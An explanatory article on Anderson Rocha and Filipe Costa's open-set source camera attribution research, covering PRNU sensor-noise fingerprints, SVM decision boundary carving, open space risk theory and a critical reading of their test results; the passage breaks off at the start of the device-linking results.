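# Anderson Rocha's work on tracing photographs to cameras when the true camera may be unknown

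## The forensic question and the noise a camera leaves in its pictures

Source camera attribution, a part of digital image forensics, is the attempt to establish which camera took a photograph. It is usually compared to ballistics, where grooves on a bullet can tie it to one gun. A camera's sensor also leaves marks in its pictures, and these differ even between two cameras of the same model. Between 2012 and 2014, Anderson Rocha, a computer scientist at the University of Campinas in Brazil, worked with the master's student Filipe de Oliveira Costa and several co-authors on a version of the problem that most earlier research had not addressed, in which the true camera may be one the investigators have never had.

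Police may seize a suspect's camera and find several hundred pictures of child abuse on the suspect's computer. The suspect may have taken some of them, while other people took the rest with cameras that the police have not seized and may never seize. The same folders also contain ordinary snapshots from friends and websites. *Open set source camera attribution and device linking* (Costa, Silva and colleagues, 2014) points out that investigators would like to exclude these innocuous pictures from the evidence.

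Costa (2012), in *Atribuição de fonte em imagens provenientes de câmeras digitais*, the master's thesis behind much of this work, notes that matching a picture to a seized camera could turn a suspected consumer of child abuse images into a suspected producer. A false match could do the same to someone who never took such a picture. In Binghamton University's *Research links digital images, cameras*, the engineer Jessica Fridrich says that the defence often claims either that the pictures came from another camera or that the children in them are not real. Attribution bears directly on the first claim. Costa thinks it also helps with the second, since a match indicates that the picture came from a camera rather than from editing software. That argument seems weaker, because pasting a new head into a genuine photograph leaves most of the original noise in place.

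Cameras write a block of metadata called the EXIF header into the picture file, and it often identifies the camera by make, model or serial number. But anyone can edit or delete the header, so Costa ignores it. Manufacturers could build a digital watermark into the sensor instead, though Costa expects this to raise the price of cameras and possibly spoil the pictures. Most pictures in circulation have no watermark anyway, so the camera has to be identified from the pixels.

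### One model, one device, and three tasks

Some traces in the pixels identify only a camera's model. Light enters through the lens, passes through a few filters and falls on the sensor, a grid of light-sensitive elements. To save money, manufacturers make each element record a single colour, usually red, green or blue, and the camera's software fills in the two missing colours at each point from the neighbouring points, a process called demosaicing. This leaves regularities among neighbouring pixels, which can point to a make or model because manufacturers use different formulas. But two cameras of the same model use the same formula, and even different models often contain parts from the same few suppliers. If the suspect owns a popular camera, a matching model is only weak evidence that the suspect's own camera took the picture.

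Researchers therefore looked for defects peculiar to one device. Dust on the sensor leaves the same specks in successive pictures until someone cleans the sensor. Dead or oversaturated pixels stay in place, but many cameras have none, and better cameras correct them internally. An early method, proposed by Kurosawa and colleagues in 1999, used dark current, the charge that heat builds up in each pixel whether or not light reaches it, but more sophisticated cameras correct for that too. Costa reviews all of these traces and concludes that sensor noise is the most effective.

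The examiner's use of the trace depends on which cameras and pictures are available. In verification, the examiner decides whether one particular camera took a given picture. In recognition, the examiner has several known cameras and must name the one that took the picture or conclude that none of them did. Device linking needs no camera, because the examiner decides whether two pictures came from the same one. Costa gives the example of a stolen camera whose owner still has old pictures from it, which the police can compare with criminal pictures that turn up online.

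All three tasks become harder when a picture may come from an unknown camera. In a closed set, every picture under examination comes from a camera that was available in training, when the examiner sets up the method on pictures of known origin. In an open set, a picture may come from a camera that was not available then. The distinction is a general one in machine learning. *Toward Open Set Recognition*, by Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, illustrates it with face verification, where only the claimed identity is known and every other person is a potential impostor. Camera verification is similar because the examiner can collect as many pictures as needed from the seized camera, but can never collect a fair sample from all the other cameras in the world.

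Costa found that earlier work on identifying individual cameras had considered only closed sets. In the thesis, Costa counts two earlier methods as closed even though they grouped pictures by camera without any information about the cameras, because every test picture came from a fixed collection of devices. An earlier paper by Wang and colleagues did allow for cameras outside the known set, using two of its 17 cameras to define them, but its measurements came from demosaicing and so could identify only a camera's model.

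### Where the noise comes from

Costa and Rocha trace photographs to cameras using photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), the small differences in how a sensor's pixels respond to light. No factory can make every pixel equally sensitive, and the differences stay with the sensor. They multiply the signal, so a pixel that is one per cent too sensitive records 202 where it should record 200, and 20.2 where it should record 20. Dark current, by contrast, adds a pattern even when no light reaches the sensor.

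Strictly speaking, PRNU also includes some broad, slowly varying patterns that arise when light refracts on particles or optical surfaces, or when the photographer changes the zoom. Forensic methods usually exclude these patterns because they aren't always present, and rely on the pixel-by-pixel variation from manufacture.

An examiner cannot read this variation directly off a photograph, because that would require knowing what a perfect sensor would have recorded of the same scene. The variation is also faint compared with the scene and with the random noise that changes with every exposure. The examiner therefore has to estimate it, and tracing the photograph to a camera depends on that estimate being good enough.

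### The 2006 method

Lukás, Fridrich and Goljan (2006), in *Digital camera identification from sensor pattern noise*, supplied the method on which Costa and Rocha built. It begins with a set of pictures that the examiner knows to come from the camera in question. A denoising filter F produces a smoothed copy of each picture Iᵢ, and the examiner subtracts the copy from the original:

Rᵢ = Iᵢ − F(Iᵢ)

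The result Rᵢ is the noise residual. Subtracting the filtered picture from the original removes most of the scene and leaves the fine grain that the filter took out. Lukás and colleagues used a filter based on wavelets, a mathematical tool for splitting a picture into coarse and fine detail.

One residual is still a poor estimate. It mixes PRNU with random noise and with bits of the scene that the filter mistook for noise. So the examiner averages the residuals of k pictures, pixel by pixel:

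P = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

P is the camera fingerprint. Averaging preserves PRNU at full strength because its pattern is the same in every picture, while independent random noise shrinks by a factor of the square root of k, leaving about a seventh of it after 50 pictures. Averaging the residuals works better than averaging the pictures, which would carry far more of the scenes into the result. According to *PRNU-Bench* (Croitoru, Hondru and Ionescu, 2025), the 2006 paper reported that the comparison typically needs more than 50 reference pictures for the best accuracy. If the police have seized the camera, they can take as many new pictures as they need.

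Now comes the questioned picture, J. The examiner computes its residual R in the same way and correlates it with the fingerprint:

ρ = (R − R̄) · (P − P̄) / (‖R − R̄‖ ‖P − P̄‖)

The bar stands for the mean over all pixels, the dot for multiplying the two patterns pixel by pixel and adding up the products, and the double lines for the length of a pattern, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Subtracting the means removes any overall difference in level, and dividing by the lengths keeps ρ between −1 and 1. If J came from a different camera, its fine grain should be unrelated to P, so the products should largely cancel and ρ should lie near zero. If J came from this camera, the pixels that are too sensitive in P tend to be too bright in R as well, and ρ rises. Even then, ρ does not come close to 1, because a single residual consists mostly of things other than the camera's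 pattern. The examiner accepts the match if ρ exceeds a threshold T.

Croitoru and colleagues still present these formulas as the basic approach, with a neural network in place of the wavelet filter, although newer cameras create new difficulties.

The method's weak point is that a denoising filter removes some sharp edges along with the noise, so the outline of a face or a window frame ends up in the residual. In 2010 Chang-Tsun Li proposed suppressing the largest values in the residual, reasoning that values that large probably come from the scene. The version that worked best in that study replaces each value n with exp(−n²/2α²), keeps the sign of n, and sets α to 7. A value of 1 becomes about 0.99, while a value of 20, which most likely comes from an edge, drops to about 0.02. Costa shows a pair of residuals in which this visibly removes the outlines, but worries that changing the values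 introduces artefacts that could do harm in a larger collection of pictures.

The noise problem is worse in device linking, where the examiner has only one picture on each side and must correlate two single residuals, with nothing to average. Goljan and Fridrich tried this in 2007 with pictures from eight cameras. According to Costa, they detected nearly all matching pairs among uncompressed pictures, but only 66 per cent on average after JPEG compression at quality 75, because compression removes fine detail and the pattern with it.

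### Setting the threshold

Everything up to this point yields a number, and someone has to decide how large a number counts as a match. If T is low, the method attributes pictures to cameras that did not take them. If T is high, it misses pictures that the camera did take. Lukás and colleagues chose T by the Neyman–Pearson approach, a standard procedure in statistics that treats the two errors differently. The examiner first fixes a ceiling α (unrelated to Li's α) on the rate of false acceptances:

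P(ρ > T, given that another camera took the picture) ≤ α

Here P( ) means probability. The examiner then takes the lowest threshold that satisfies the ceiling, since it rejects the fewest true matches. This order of priorities suits a criminal court, where a false match can help convict an innocent person and a missed one usually means the prosecution loses a piece of evidence.

Costa and Rocha objected to the words "another camera". To find the probability in that formula, the examiner needs correlations between the fingerprint and pictures from other cameras, but has only the cameras in the laboratory to work with. According to Costa, the 2006 method sets its threshold on the assumption that samples from all the relevant cameras are available. The test Costa describes used nine cameras, so a ceiling of, say, one false acceptance in a thousand is established only for those nine. If pictures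 from an unseen camera correlate a little more strongly with the suspect's fingerprint, the true rate of false matches is above the ceiling, and the examiner could not tell from the training pictures.

The objection is a good one, but it concerns only the promised error rate. A threshold can already reject a picture from an unknown camera, whereas a method that simply chose the known camera with the highest correlation would always attribute the picture to one of them. If pictures from other cameras gave correlations near zero whichever camera took them, nine cameras would be enough to set T sensibly. The only way to find out whether they do is to keep some cameras out of training and test on them afterwards.

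Thresholds had already been set with outsiders in mind. Costa credits Phillips and colleagues, who in 2005 described an evaluation of face recognition in which an identification counts only if its score passes a threshold, so that the system can reject strangers. For cameras, Costa and Rocha did more than choose a better T. They doubted that a single correlation provides enough information about a picture, so they replaced it with 36 measurements and a trained classifier, whose boundary they then moved.

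### The sequence of publications

The camera work and the general theory developed at the same time. Walter Scheirer, Rocha, Archana Sapkota and Terrance Boult submitted *Toward Open Set Recognition* in August 2011, and it appeared online in November 2012 and in print in July 2013. In October 2011, *Vision of the Unseen* (Rocha, Scheirer and colleagues, 2011) surveyed image forensics as a whole, from source cameras to forgery and hidden data. Rocha wrote it with Scheirer and Boult, both of the University of Colorado at Colorado Springs, and Siome Goldenstein of Campinas. Costa defended the thesis, which Rocha supervised, on 6 July 2012. The same year, Costa, Michael Eckmann, Scheirer and Rocha presented the method in *Open Set Source Camera Attribution* (Costa, Eckmann and colleagues, 2012) at SIBGRAPI, a Brazilian conference on graphics and imaging. The four wrote the 2014 article in *Pattern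 Recognition Letters* with Ewerton Silva. It covers both attribution and device linking, and cites the survey, the conference paper and the theory paper. FAPESP, the São Paulo state research foundation, funded Costa's master's project, and its young-investigator grant to Rocha for digital forensics supported the survey, the theory paper and the 2014 article. The US Office of Naval Research, the US Army and Microsoft also funded the theory paper.

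## How the method decides, and what open-set theory adds

The 36 measurements that Costa and Rocha feed to their classifier are correlations between noise residuals and camera fingerprints, as in the 2006 method.

### The 36 measurements

Costa cuts nine 512-by-512-pixel squares out of every picture, five in and around the centre and four in the corners. The 2006 method used only one region, in the centre. Some parts of a picture show the sensor's pattern more clearly than others, and amateur photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, where its details get into the residual. Costa also hoped to benefit from vignetting, the darkening that some cameras produce towards the corners. That gain seems doubtful, because the darkening is gradual enough that the denoising filter should leave most of it in the smoothed copy, and two cameras of the same model would probably share it anyway.

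Each of the nine squares has red, green and blue channels and a luminance channel, a weighted sum of the other three that represents brightness. The examiner first builds a separate fingerprint of the camera for each of the 36 combinations of square and channel. The examiner then extracts the 36 corresponding residuals from the questioned picture and correlates each one with the matching fingerprint. To compare the picture with a second camera, the examiner computes another 36 correlations.

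The 36 numbers are partly redundant. Luminance is calculated from the other three channels, and the nine squares must overlap in the smallest pictures in Costa's collection, which are 1600 by 1200 pixels.

Fixed squares of 512 by 512 pixels let the examiner compare pictures of different sizes. Two patterns must have the same dimensions to be correlated, and the largest pictures in the collection measure 4752 by 3168 pixels. To compare whole pictures, the examiner would have to resize one of them, which blends neighbouring pixels and disturbs the noise, or pad the smaller one with zeros. Fixed squares don't help with a picture that someone has cropped or shrunk, because its corners no longer correspond to the corners of the sensor.

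For device linking, Costa uses the same nine squares but only the red, green and blue channels, which gives 27 correlations between the residuals of the two pictures. The classifier then learns to distinguish pairs taken by the same camera from pairs taken by different cameras. The rest of the procedure is the same as for a single camera.

### From 36 numbers to a score

Suppose the police want to know whether a seized camera took a picture. The examiner computes the 36 correlations with that camera's fingerprint for each picture in a training set, then labels pictures from the seized camera +1 and pictures from the other available cameras −1. The training set must not include pictures used to make the fingerprint, because a picture correlates too well with an average that includes it.

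A support vector machine (SVM) separates the two groups by the boundary with the widest margin. In its simplest form the boundary is flat. Costa instead uses a radial kernel, a formula for how close two lists of measurements x and x′ are:

K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²)

K equals 1 when the two lists are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and γ controls how quickly it falls. The SVM gives a new picture z the score

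f(z) = y₁α₁K(x₁, z) + … + yₘαₘK(xₘ, z) + b

Here x₁ to xₘ are the training pictures and y₁ to yₘ their labels. Training finds the weights α, which are zero for most pictures well away from the boundary, and the constant b, the bias. Training pictures from the seized camera raise the score of anything close to them, and those from other cameras lower the score of anything close to them. An ordinary SVM accepts z if f(z) is at least 0.

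The resulting boundary can curve, which could help when, say, a detailed face in the middle of a picture spoils the central correlations while the corners still match well. A flat boundary gave worse results. Costa tries many combinations of γ and the penalty for training errors, and keeps the best.

For recognition, the examiner trains one SVM per known camera. If every SVM rejects the picture, the method attributes it to an unknown camera. If several accept it, the method names the camera with the highest score. That last rule is rough, because a score of 0.5 from one SVM may not mean the same as 0.5 from another.

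### Decision boundary carving

After training, Costa moves the boundary. The procedure computes the scores of all the training pictures and tries thresholds ε from the lowest score to the highest. For each one it calculates balanced accuracy:

A(ε) = ½ × (share of matches with f ≥ ε + share of non-matches with f < ε)

It keeps the ε with the lowest value of 1/A, which is also the one with the highest balanced accuracy, and from then on accepts a picture z if f(z) ≥ ε. (Costa's formula for the moved boundary has ε with the opposite sign, but the decision rule and the pseudo-code agree on this version.)

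In an invented example of the search, four training pictures from the seized camera score 1.2, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.2, and four from other cameras score −1.4, −0.9, −0.6 and −0.3. A later picture, from a camera that was not in training, scores −0.22.

| Threshold ε | Matches accepted | Non-matches rejected | Balanced accuracy | Picture from the unknown camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 87.5% | rejected |
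| −0.25 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 100% | accepted |
| −0.2 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 100% | rejected |

Carving has improved the training result but also produced a false match. The thresholds −0.25 and −0.2 do equally well in training, but only −0.25 accepts the unknown picture. Costa's pseudo-code starts at the lowest score and replaces its choice only when a later threshold does strictly better, so in steps of 0.05 it would choose −0.25.

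The tie in the invented numbers occurs whenever an SVM separates its training pictures cleanly. Every match then scores at least 1 and every non-match at most −1, so all thresholds between those values have a balanced accuracy of 100%. Taken literally, the pseudo-code would pick a threshold close to −1, but Costa's actual program may have handled ties differently.

The search can also tighten the boundary. If the highest non-match had scored 0.1 and the lowest match 0.2, the search would have raised ε above 0. Costa describes the two directions as being stricter or more lenient about what counts as a match. The adjustment is meant to deal with unknown cameras, but only the known cameras determine its direction.

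Balanced accuracy also drops the 2006 method's priority on avoiding false matches. Suppose the examiner trains with 30 pictures from each of 15 cameras. Each camera then has 30 matches and 420 non-matches, so missing one match lowers balanced accuracy as much as accepting 14 non-matches. The search would therefore allow 13 more false matches in training to gain a single true one. This is hard to defend for evidence in a criminal trial. An examiner could instead keep the 2006 method's ceiling on false matches and search only among the thresholds that meet it.

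### Open space risk

The general theory from Scheirer and colleagues approaches unknown classes differently, starting from the fact that a flat boundary divides space into two halves. They imagine a classifier trained to recognize pictures of dogs, with frogs and birds as the other classes. It labels everything on the dogs' side of the boundary a dog, however far it lies from any dog in the training set, so it may well label a raccoon a dog.

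They call the region far from the known examples open space, and define open space risk as the share of the accepted region that lies in it:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

In this formula, f(x) is 1 where the classifier accepts and 0 elsewhere, O is the accepted open space, and S is a large ball containing O and all the matching training examples. If a classifier accepts ten units of volume and only two lie near matching examples, the risk is 0.8. The formula uses volume instead of probability because nobody knows how likely the unseen classes are or where their examples will fall. Scheirer and colleagues present this as only one possible definition of the risk.

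A classifier could keep this risk low by accepting almost nothing, but it would then miss most of the true matches. They therefore define open set recognition as finding the classifier f that minimises

R_O(f) + λR_E(f)

where R_E is the error on the training examples and λ sets how much that error counts. They also allow a hard limit on either kind of training error, such as a maximum rate of false acceptances. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) still uses the same measure of risk and describes the same trade-off.

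The theory paper also proposes a number for how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

Target classes are the ones the classifier has to identify. In Costa's largest recognition test, 15 cameras were available in training and 35 appeared in testing. With the 15 known cameras as targets, openness is 1 − √(30/50), or about 0.23. If the task is to verify a single camera, with the same 15 in training, openness falls to 0.09. With only two known cameras, both targets, it rises to 0.67.

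These figures describe a test and have little bearing on a criminal case. If the picture could have come from any of 1,000 cameras, the openness would rise from 0.23 to 0.83. The formula also counts cameras but ignores how similar their noise is, so two tests with the same openness may differ greatly in difficulty.

### The 1-vs-set machine

Scheirer and colleagues built a classifier, the 1-vs-set machine, to go with the definition. It starts from an SVM with a flat boundary and adds a second plane parallel to the first, on the far side of the matching examples. The classifier accepts only what falls between the two planes, so it also rejects examples that lie too far out on the matching side.

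The planes start out just enclosing all the matching training examples. The procedure then moves them step by step from one training score to the next, looking for the lowest sum of training error and a simplified open space risk:

R = w/w₊ + w₊/w + p_A m_A + p_B m_B

Here w is the distance between the planes and w₊ is the distance needed to enclose all the matching training examples. The first term penalises a slab that is too wide, and the second penalises a slab that is too narrow. Their sum is smallest, at 2, when w equals w₊, and rises to 2.5 if the slab is twice or half that width. The last two terms concern the margins m_A and m_B beside the near and far planes, with weights p_A and p_B that the user chooses. A final adjustment places each plane between neighbouring training scores, or somewhat beyond the last one.

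Scheirer and colleagues tested the 1-vs-set machine on 88 kinds of object, taking the non-matching test pictures from a different collection than the training pictures. When training included only three non-matching classes, it made 8,129 fewer false acceptances than an SVM with a flat boundary and 10,377 fewer than one with a radial kernel. The radial SVMs used the software's default settings, whereas Costa searched for good ones. This may partly explain why flat boundaries did better on objects and curved ones did better on cameras.

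The second plane helps, but the theoretical argument for it has a gap. Scheirer and colleagues argue that the slab's open space risk goes to zero because the slab takes up a vanishing share of an ever larger ball. But their formula divides by the volume the classifier accepts, not the volume of the ball. The slab extends infinitely in every direction parallel to the planes, so almost all of it lies far from the training examples, and its risk under the formula approaches 1. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) similarly objects that the slab still takes up infinite space.

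Decision boundary carving shifts a trained SVM's boundary, as the 1-vs-set machine does, but it minimises 1/A, which depends only on the training pictures. In the theory's terms, it keeps the empirical risk R_E and drops the open space risk R_O. Costa also tried a one-class SVM, which is closer to the 1-vs-set machine. It learned only from the seized camera's pictures, and pictures from other known cameras then helped to position two planes around that camera's pictures. It did worse than the two-class SVM with carving, as did a two-class SVM with two planes.

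### When the accepted region is bounded

A radial kernel encloses the matching examples in a bounded volume only when the bias b is negative, as Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues proved in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (2016). Scheirer and colleagues had named radial kernels as their next step and described them as having a bounded volume, which might seem to make the second plane unnecessary.

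The proof follows from the formula for the score. Far from every training picture, all the values of K are close to 0, so the sum approaches 0 and f(z) approaches b. If b is negative, the SVM rejects everything beyond some distance, so the region it accepts is bounded. If b is positive, it accepts everything beyond some distance.

Carving replaces the threshold 0 with ε, so the condition for a bounded region becomes b < ε, but the search doesn't enforce this condition. If b is −0.24 in the invented example, distant points score about −0.24, and the SVM rejects them before carving. Carving lowers the threshold to −0.25, and the classifier then accepts all of them. Carving could also make an unbounded region bounded, as it would if b were 0.1 and ε were raised to 0.15. Mendes Júnior and colleagues therefore list carving among the methods that can't guarantee a bounded region.

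Mendes Júnior and colleagues changed the training, although it would have been easy to restrict the search to thresholds above b. They added a term λb to the quantity that the SVM minimises, which pushes the bias b down. This λ is separate from the one above. When choosing the settings, they discarded any that left b at zero or above.

Most SVMs of the kind Costa trained probably have a negative bias already. Across 22 data sets, Mendes Júnior and colleagues found a negative bias in 98.5 per cent of SVMs that separated one class from all the other known classes, but in only about half of those that separated one class from one other, which is the situation of an examiner with only two cameras. The researchers' informal explanation is that several non-matching classes tend to surround the matching one. That explanation fits cameras less well, because non-matches should gather near zero correlation,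 with the matches on one side of them. Even a negative bias is not enough if carving pushes ε below it.

They also say that carving rarely moves the boundary away from the matching examples. Costa's tests suggest otherwise, since carving accepted more true matches and rejected fewer non-matches, as a looser boundary would.

For cameras, boundedness may matter less than the theorem suggests. Correlations lie between −1 and 1, and *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020) points out that when measurements have fixed limits, a classifier can bound the region it accepts by rejecting anything outside them. It then matters how much the classifier accepts within those limits and whether pictures from unknown cameras fall in that accepted region. Most of these pictures should have correlations near zero, like the known non-matches the SVM already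 learns from. Bounding the region could even lead the classifier to reject some of the best evidence of a match. A picture that correlates unusually strongly with the fingerprint lies far from the ordinary matches, so with a large γ its score approaches b.

False matches are more likely to come from an unknown camera whose pictures correlate slightly better with the fingerprint than those of the known cameras do. Such pictures fall near the boundary, where the outcome depends on the choice of ε and little on the volume of distant space. An examiner could prepare for them by leaving some known cameras out of the SVM's training and including their pictures when choosing ε. Mendes Júnior, Bondi and colleagues later did something similar in *An In-Depth Study on Open-Set Camera Model Identification* (2019), holding out known camera models to stand in for unknown ones.

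## The image collections and the test results

Costa and Rocha tested the method on two collections of pictures. The one in the 2012 conference paper had 150 pictures from each of 25 cameras. The one in Costa's thesis had 8,500 pictures from 35 cameras, with at least 150 from each.

### The pictures

The larger collection covers compact cameras, single-lens reflex cameras and five phones. The pictures show indoor and outdoor scenes in good and bad light, with and without flash, at various focus and optical zoom settings. Each picture has its camera's native resolution and compression quality. The photographers always held the camera horizontally, and nobody edited, rotated or rescaled the pictures. This makes the task easier than it would be with cropped or shrunken pictures from the web.

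Costa considered the collection itself a major contribution and meant it to be public. *Além do óbvio* (Carvalho, Silva and colleagues, 2012), an overview of the laboratory's work, gives a download address for it. Costa names a download page at Unicamp (the University of Campinas), which lists other collections, including fruit and vegetables, faces and eyes, but not the camera pictures. Researchers have to request several of the listed collections by email and would probably have to do the same for the camera pictures.

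A newer collection by Croitoru and colleagues has 126 cameras, some released as late as 2024, which all photographed the same views of an office so that a method could not tell them apart by what they had photographed. This could have happened in Costa's tests, because Costa divided each camera's pictures at random and two shots of the same scene could end up on opposite sides of a comparison. A few of the correct matches may therefore be partly due to traces of the scene in the residuals. This would raise the scores of all the methods Costa compared, though not necessarily by the same amount.

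### How Costa kept cameras out of training

Costa split the pictures into five groups. He used three to make the camera fingerprints, one to train the SVM and one to test it, so a camera with 150 pictures had 90 for its fingerprint, 30 for training and 30 for testing. He repeated this five times with the groups in different roles. The training pictures came only from the known cameras, but the test pictures came from all 35.

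In the main tests, cameras 16 to 35 were never available in training. Costa made 15, 10, 5 or 2 of the other cameras available and tried several combinations of cameras for the smaller numbers, including seven different pairs. The results are averages over the known cameras and the five repetitions.

The test results are balanced accuracies, because plain accuracy would mean little. If all 35 cameras supplied the same number of test pictures, a method that rejected every picture would have a plain accuracy of 97 per cent but a balanced accuracy of only 50 per cent.

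### Verification

With 15 of the 25 cameras known, the full method reached a balanced accuracy of 98.10 per cent in the 2012 paper, against 94.54 per cent for the 2006 method. On the larger collection, Costa also tested the parts of the method separately:

| Method (balanced accuracy, %) | 15 known | 10 known | 5 known | 2 known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 method | 93.9 | 93.2 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| Li's version of it | 93.4 | 92.9 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
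| SVM, central square only | 91.1 | 91.1 | 93.2 | 93.8 |
| SVM, central square, with carving | 95.1 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 93.8 |
| SVM, all nine squares | 96.0 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 96.0 |
| SVM, all nine squares, with carving | 97.2 | 96.9 | 96.5 | 95.1 |

With 15 known cameras and only the central square, an SVM alone did worse than the 2006 method. Adding the other eight squares raised the result by 4.9 points. Carving raised it by 4.0 points when the SVM used only the central square, but by 1.2 points when it used all nine. The extra squares correct most of the errors that carving can correct.

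The gain from carving also shrinks as the number of known cameras falls. With all nine squares, the gain drops from 1.2 points to 0.7 and then 0.3, and with two known cameras carving makes the result 0.9 points worse. The 2012 paper shows a larger loss with two known cameras, from 96.43 to 94.49 per cent. This is a weakness in a technique meant to deal with unknown cameras, since it helps least when the most cameras are unknown. A likely reason is that with two known cameras, all the non-matches in training come from a single camera, and the search fits the threshold to that camera's peculiarities.

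Even the gain of 1.2 points is smaller than the standard deviations of about 1.5 points that Costa reports for the two results. The evidence that the extra squares help is stronger, because they improve the result at every number of known cameras.

Carvalho and colleagues report that the method was about 98 per cent accurate with 15 of 35 cameras known. The figure in the thesis for that test is 97.2 per cent, and the higher figure fits the earlier test with 25 cameras better.

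### Carving increased the number of false matches

Balanced accuracy combines missed matches and false matches, and carving affected them in opposite ways. Costa reports the two separately for 15 known cameras, first when the test pictures came only from those 15 and then when they came from all 35:

| Method | True matches accepted | Non-matches rejected, 15 cameras in test | Non-matches rejected, 35 cameras in test |
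|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 method | 92.59% | 96.83% | 95.37% |
| SVM, all squares | 92.15% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SVM, all squares, with carving | 95.8% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| One-class SVM, flat boundary | 89.7% | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| One-class SVM, radial kernel | 87.2% | 91.4% | 90.7% |

Carving raised the share of true matches accepted from 92.15 to 95.8 per cent. In the test with all 35 cameras, it also lowered the share of non-matches rejected from 99.5 to 98.2 per cent, so false matches more than tripled, from 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. This increase in the thesis contradicts Costa and colleagues' description of carving as a way "to decrease false matches from unknown classes". Balanced accuracy rose only because the gain in true matches accepted was larger than the loss in non-matches rejected.

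An examiner who cares most about avoiding false matches should therefore use the SVM without carving. It accepts about as many true matches as the 2006 method and roughly a ninth as many false ones.

The same figures support the objection that Costa and Rocha had raised against thresholds set on a few laboratory cameras. Each known camera is tested against pictures from 34 others, 14 known and 20 unknown. If all of these supplied equally many pictures, the carved SVM's false-match rates of 0.8 per cent for known cameras and 1.8 per cent overall imply a rate of about 2.5 per cent for unknown ones. By the same calculation, the 2006 method's rate rises from 3.2 per cent for known cameras to about 5.7 per cent for unknown ones, and the rate for the SVM without carving rises from 0.1 to about 0.8 per cent. For all three methods, a test on known cameras alone would have underestimated the error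 rate. Costa nevertheless describes the results of the two tests as similar, which is true of the percentages of correct rejections but not of the error rates.

The one-class SVMs did worse than even the 2006 method on both kinds of error. The thesis probably contains a copying mistake here. With all nine squares, the flat and radial versions have exactly the same four standard deviations, which also match those the 2012 paper gives for its final two-class method. The averages differ and may well be right, but the standard deviations are unreliable.

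The 2014 article extended the experiments to thousands of pictures from the web, taken under uncontrolled conditions. Costa and colleagues report a significant advantage over the best earlier methods on these pictures. However, they compared whole methods, so a method with nine squares could perform better even if carving added false matches.

### Recognition among 15 cameras

For recognition, Costa made cameras 1 to 15 available and tested on all 35. Costa's method averaged 91.39 per cent correct answers, compared with 78.18 per cent for the 2006 method and 74.63 per cent for Li's version.

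These averages give equal weight to each of the 15 known cameras and to the group of all unknown cameras, so the unknown pictures count for only a sixteenth of the result. This hides most of the difference between the methods. Costa's method rejected 91.50 per cent of the pictures from unknown cameras, while the 2006 method rejected only 55.49 per cent and attributed the rest to one of the 15. Costa's own formula for recognition accuracy divides correct answers by the number of test pictures. If every camera supplied the same number of pictures, Costa's method would still score about 91 per cent under that formula, but the 2006 method would drop to about 66 per cent.

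The 2006 method does much worse here than in verification because each picture has 15 chances of a false match. With a false-match rate of 4.63 per cent per camera, 15 independent comparisons would produce at least one false match for about half of all pictures, and the actual figure for unknown cameras was 44.5 per cent. *Open-Set Source Camera Device Identification of Digital Images Using Deep Learning* describes existing techniques as failing when a picture comes from a camera that was not in training. That is too strong for the 2006 method in verification, but fair enough when the method has to choose among 15 cameras.

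The recognition results do not quite fit the verification results. The method can declare a picture from a known camera unknown only if that camera's own SVM rejects it. The carved SVMs missed 4.2 per cent of true matches in verification, so the method should have declared at most about 4.2 per cent of the pictures from known cameras unknown. The average for the 15 cameras was 7.7 per cent. Costa says that the recognition test used carving, but this figure looks more like the result of SVMs without carving, which missed 7.85 per cent in verification. If the test did not use carving, then carving had no part in the good result for unknown cameras.

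### Which cameras the methods confused

Many of the 2006 method's errors involved Sony cameras. It attributed 38 per cent of the pictures from a Cybershot DSC-H20, and 25 per cent of those from a DSC-W125, to a Cybershot DSC-W50. The figures were 63 and 61 per cent with Li's version, and 2 and 3 per cent with Costa's method.

Such errors would be very rare if the noise of different cameras were unrelated, as the basic theory assumes. The fingerprints must have picked up something the pictures had in common, probably a trace of similar processing inside the cameras. Binghamton University's *Camera Fingerprint*, a published program for this kind of comparison, removes a so-called linear pattern from the noise in one step and suppresses periodic traces of JPEG compression and other processing in another. According to its instructions, leaving out the second step significantly raises error rates.

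Costa's method had a similar problem with camera 3, a Sony Cybershot DSC-H55. It attributed 4.71 per cent of all unknown pictures to this camera, more than half of its false matches in the recognition test. The other two methods attributed 5.50 and 6.29 per cent to it. Each of the 20 unknown cameras supplied roughly 5 per cent of the unknown pictures, so the error might come almost entirely from one of them. It could plausibly be camera 21, a Sony Cybershot DSC-W330 with the same resolution, but Costa does not break the unknown pictures down by camera. If this guess is right, the method works well for nearly all unknown cameras but fails almost completely for one, and an average error rate would not show this.

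### Two cameras of the same model

Costa tested whether the method can tell apart two cameras of the same model, using three pairs: two iPhone 4s, two Canon EOS 50Ds and two Panasonic Lumix DMC-FZ35s. Training used one pair at a time, and testing used all 35 cameras. The SVM with all squares reached a balanced accuracy of 95.7 per cent, slightly below the 96.0 per cent for the ordinary pairs. Carving again lowered the accuracy, to 94.4 per cent. The 2006 method reached 93.1 per cent.

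Costa concludes that the method can identify the specific device, but this test is weak evidence for that. The twin is one of the 34 cameras whose pictures the SVM should reject, so even if the SVM accepted every picture from the twin, balanced accuracy would fall by only about 1.5 points.

The recognition test gives better evidence, although Costa does not use it for this purpose. Three of the 15 known cameras had a twin among the unknown ones: the iPhone 4, the Canon EOS 50D and a Kodak EasyShare Z981. If the method could not tell twins apart, it would have attributed about 5 per cent of the unknown pictures to each of the three. It attributed 0.29 per cent to the iPhone, 0.28 per cent to the Canon and none to the Kodak. So at most about 6 per cent of the pictures from either of the first two twins were attributed to the known camera of the same model. Three pairs is a small sample, but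 the camera's individual noise clearly mattered more than its model.

### Linking two pictures

For device linking, the classifier receives 27 correlations between the residuals of two pictures. Costa formed 10,000 pairs of pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. In half of the pairs, both pictures came from the same camera, and in the other half, from different cameras, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

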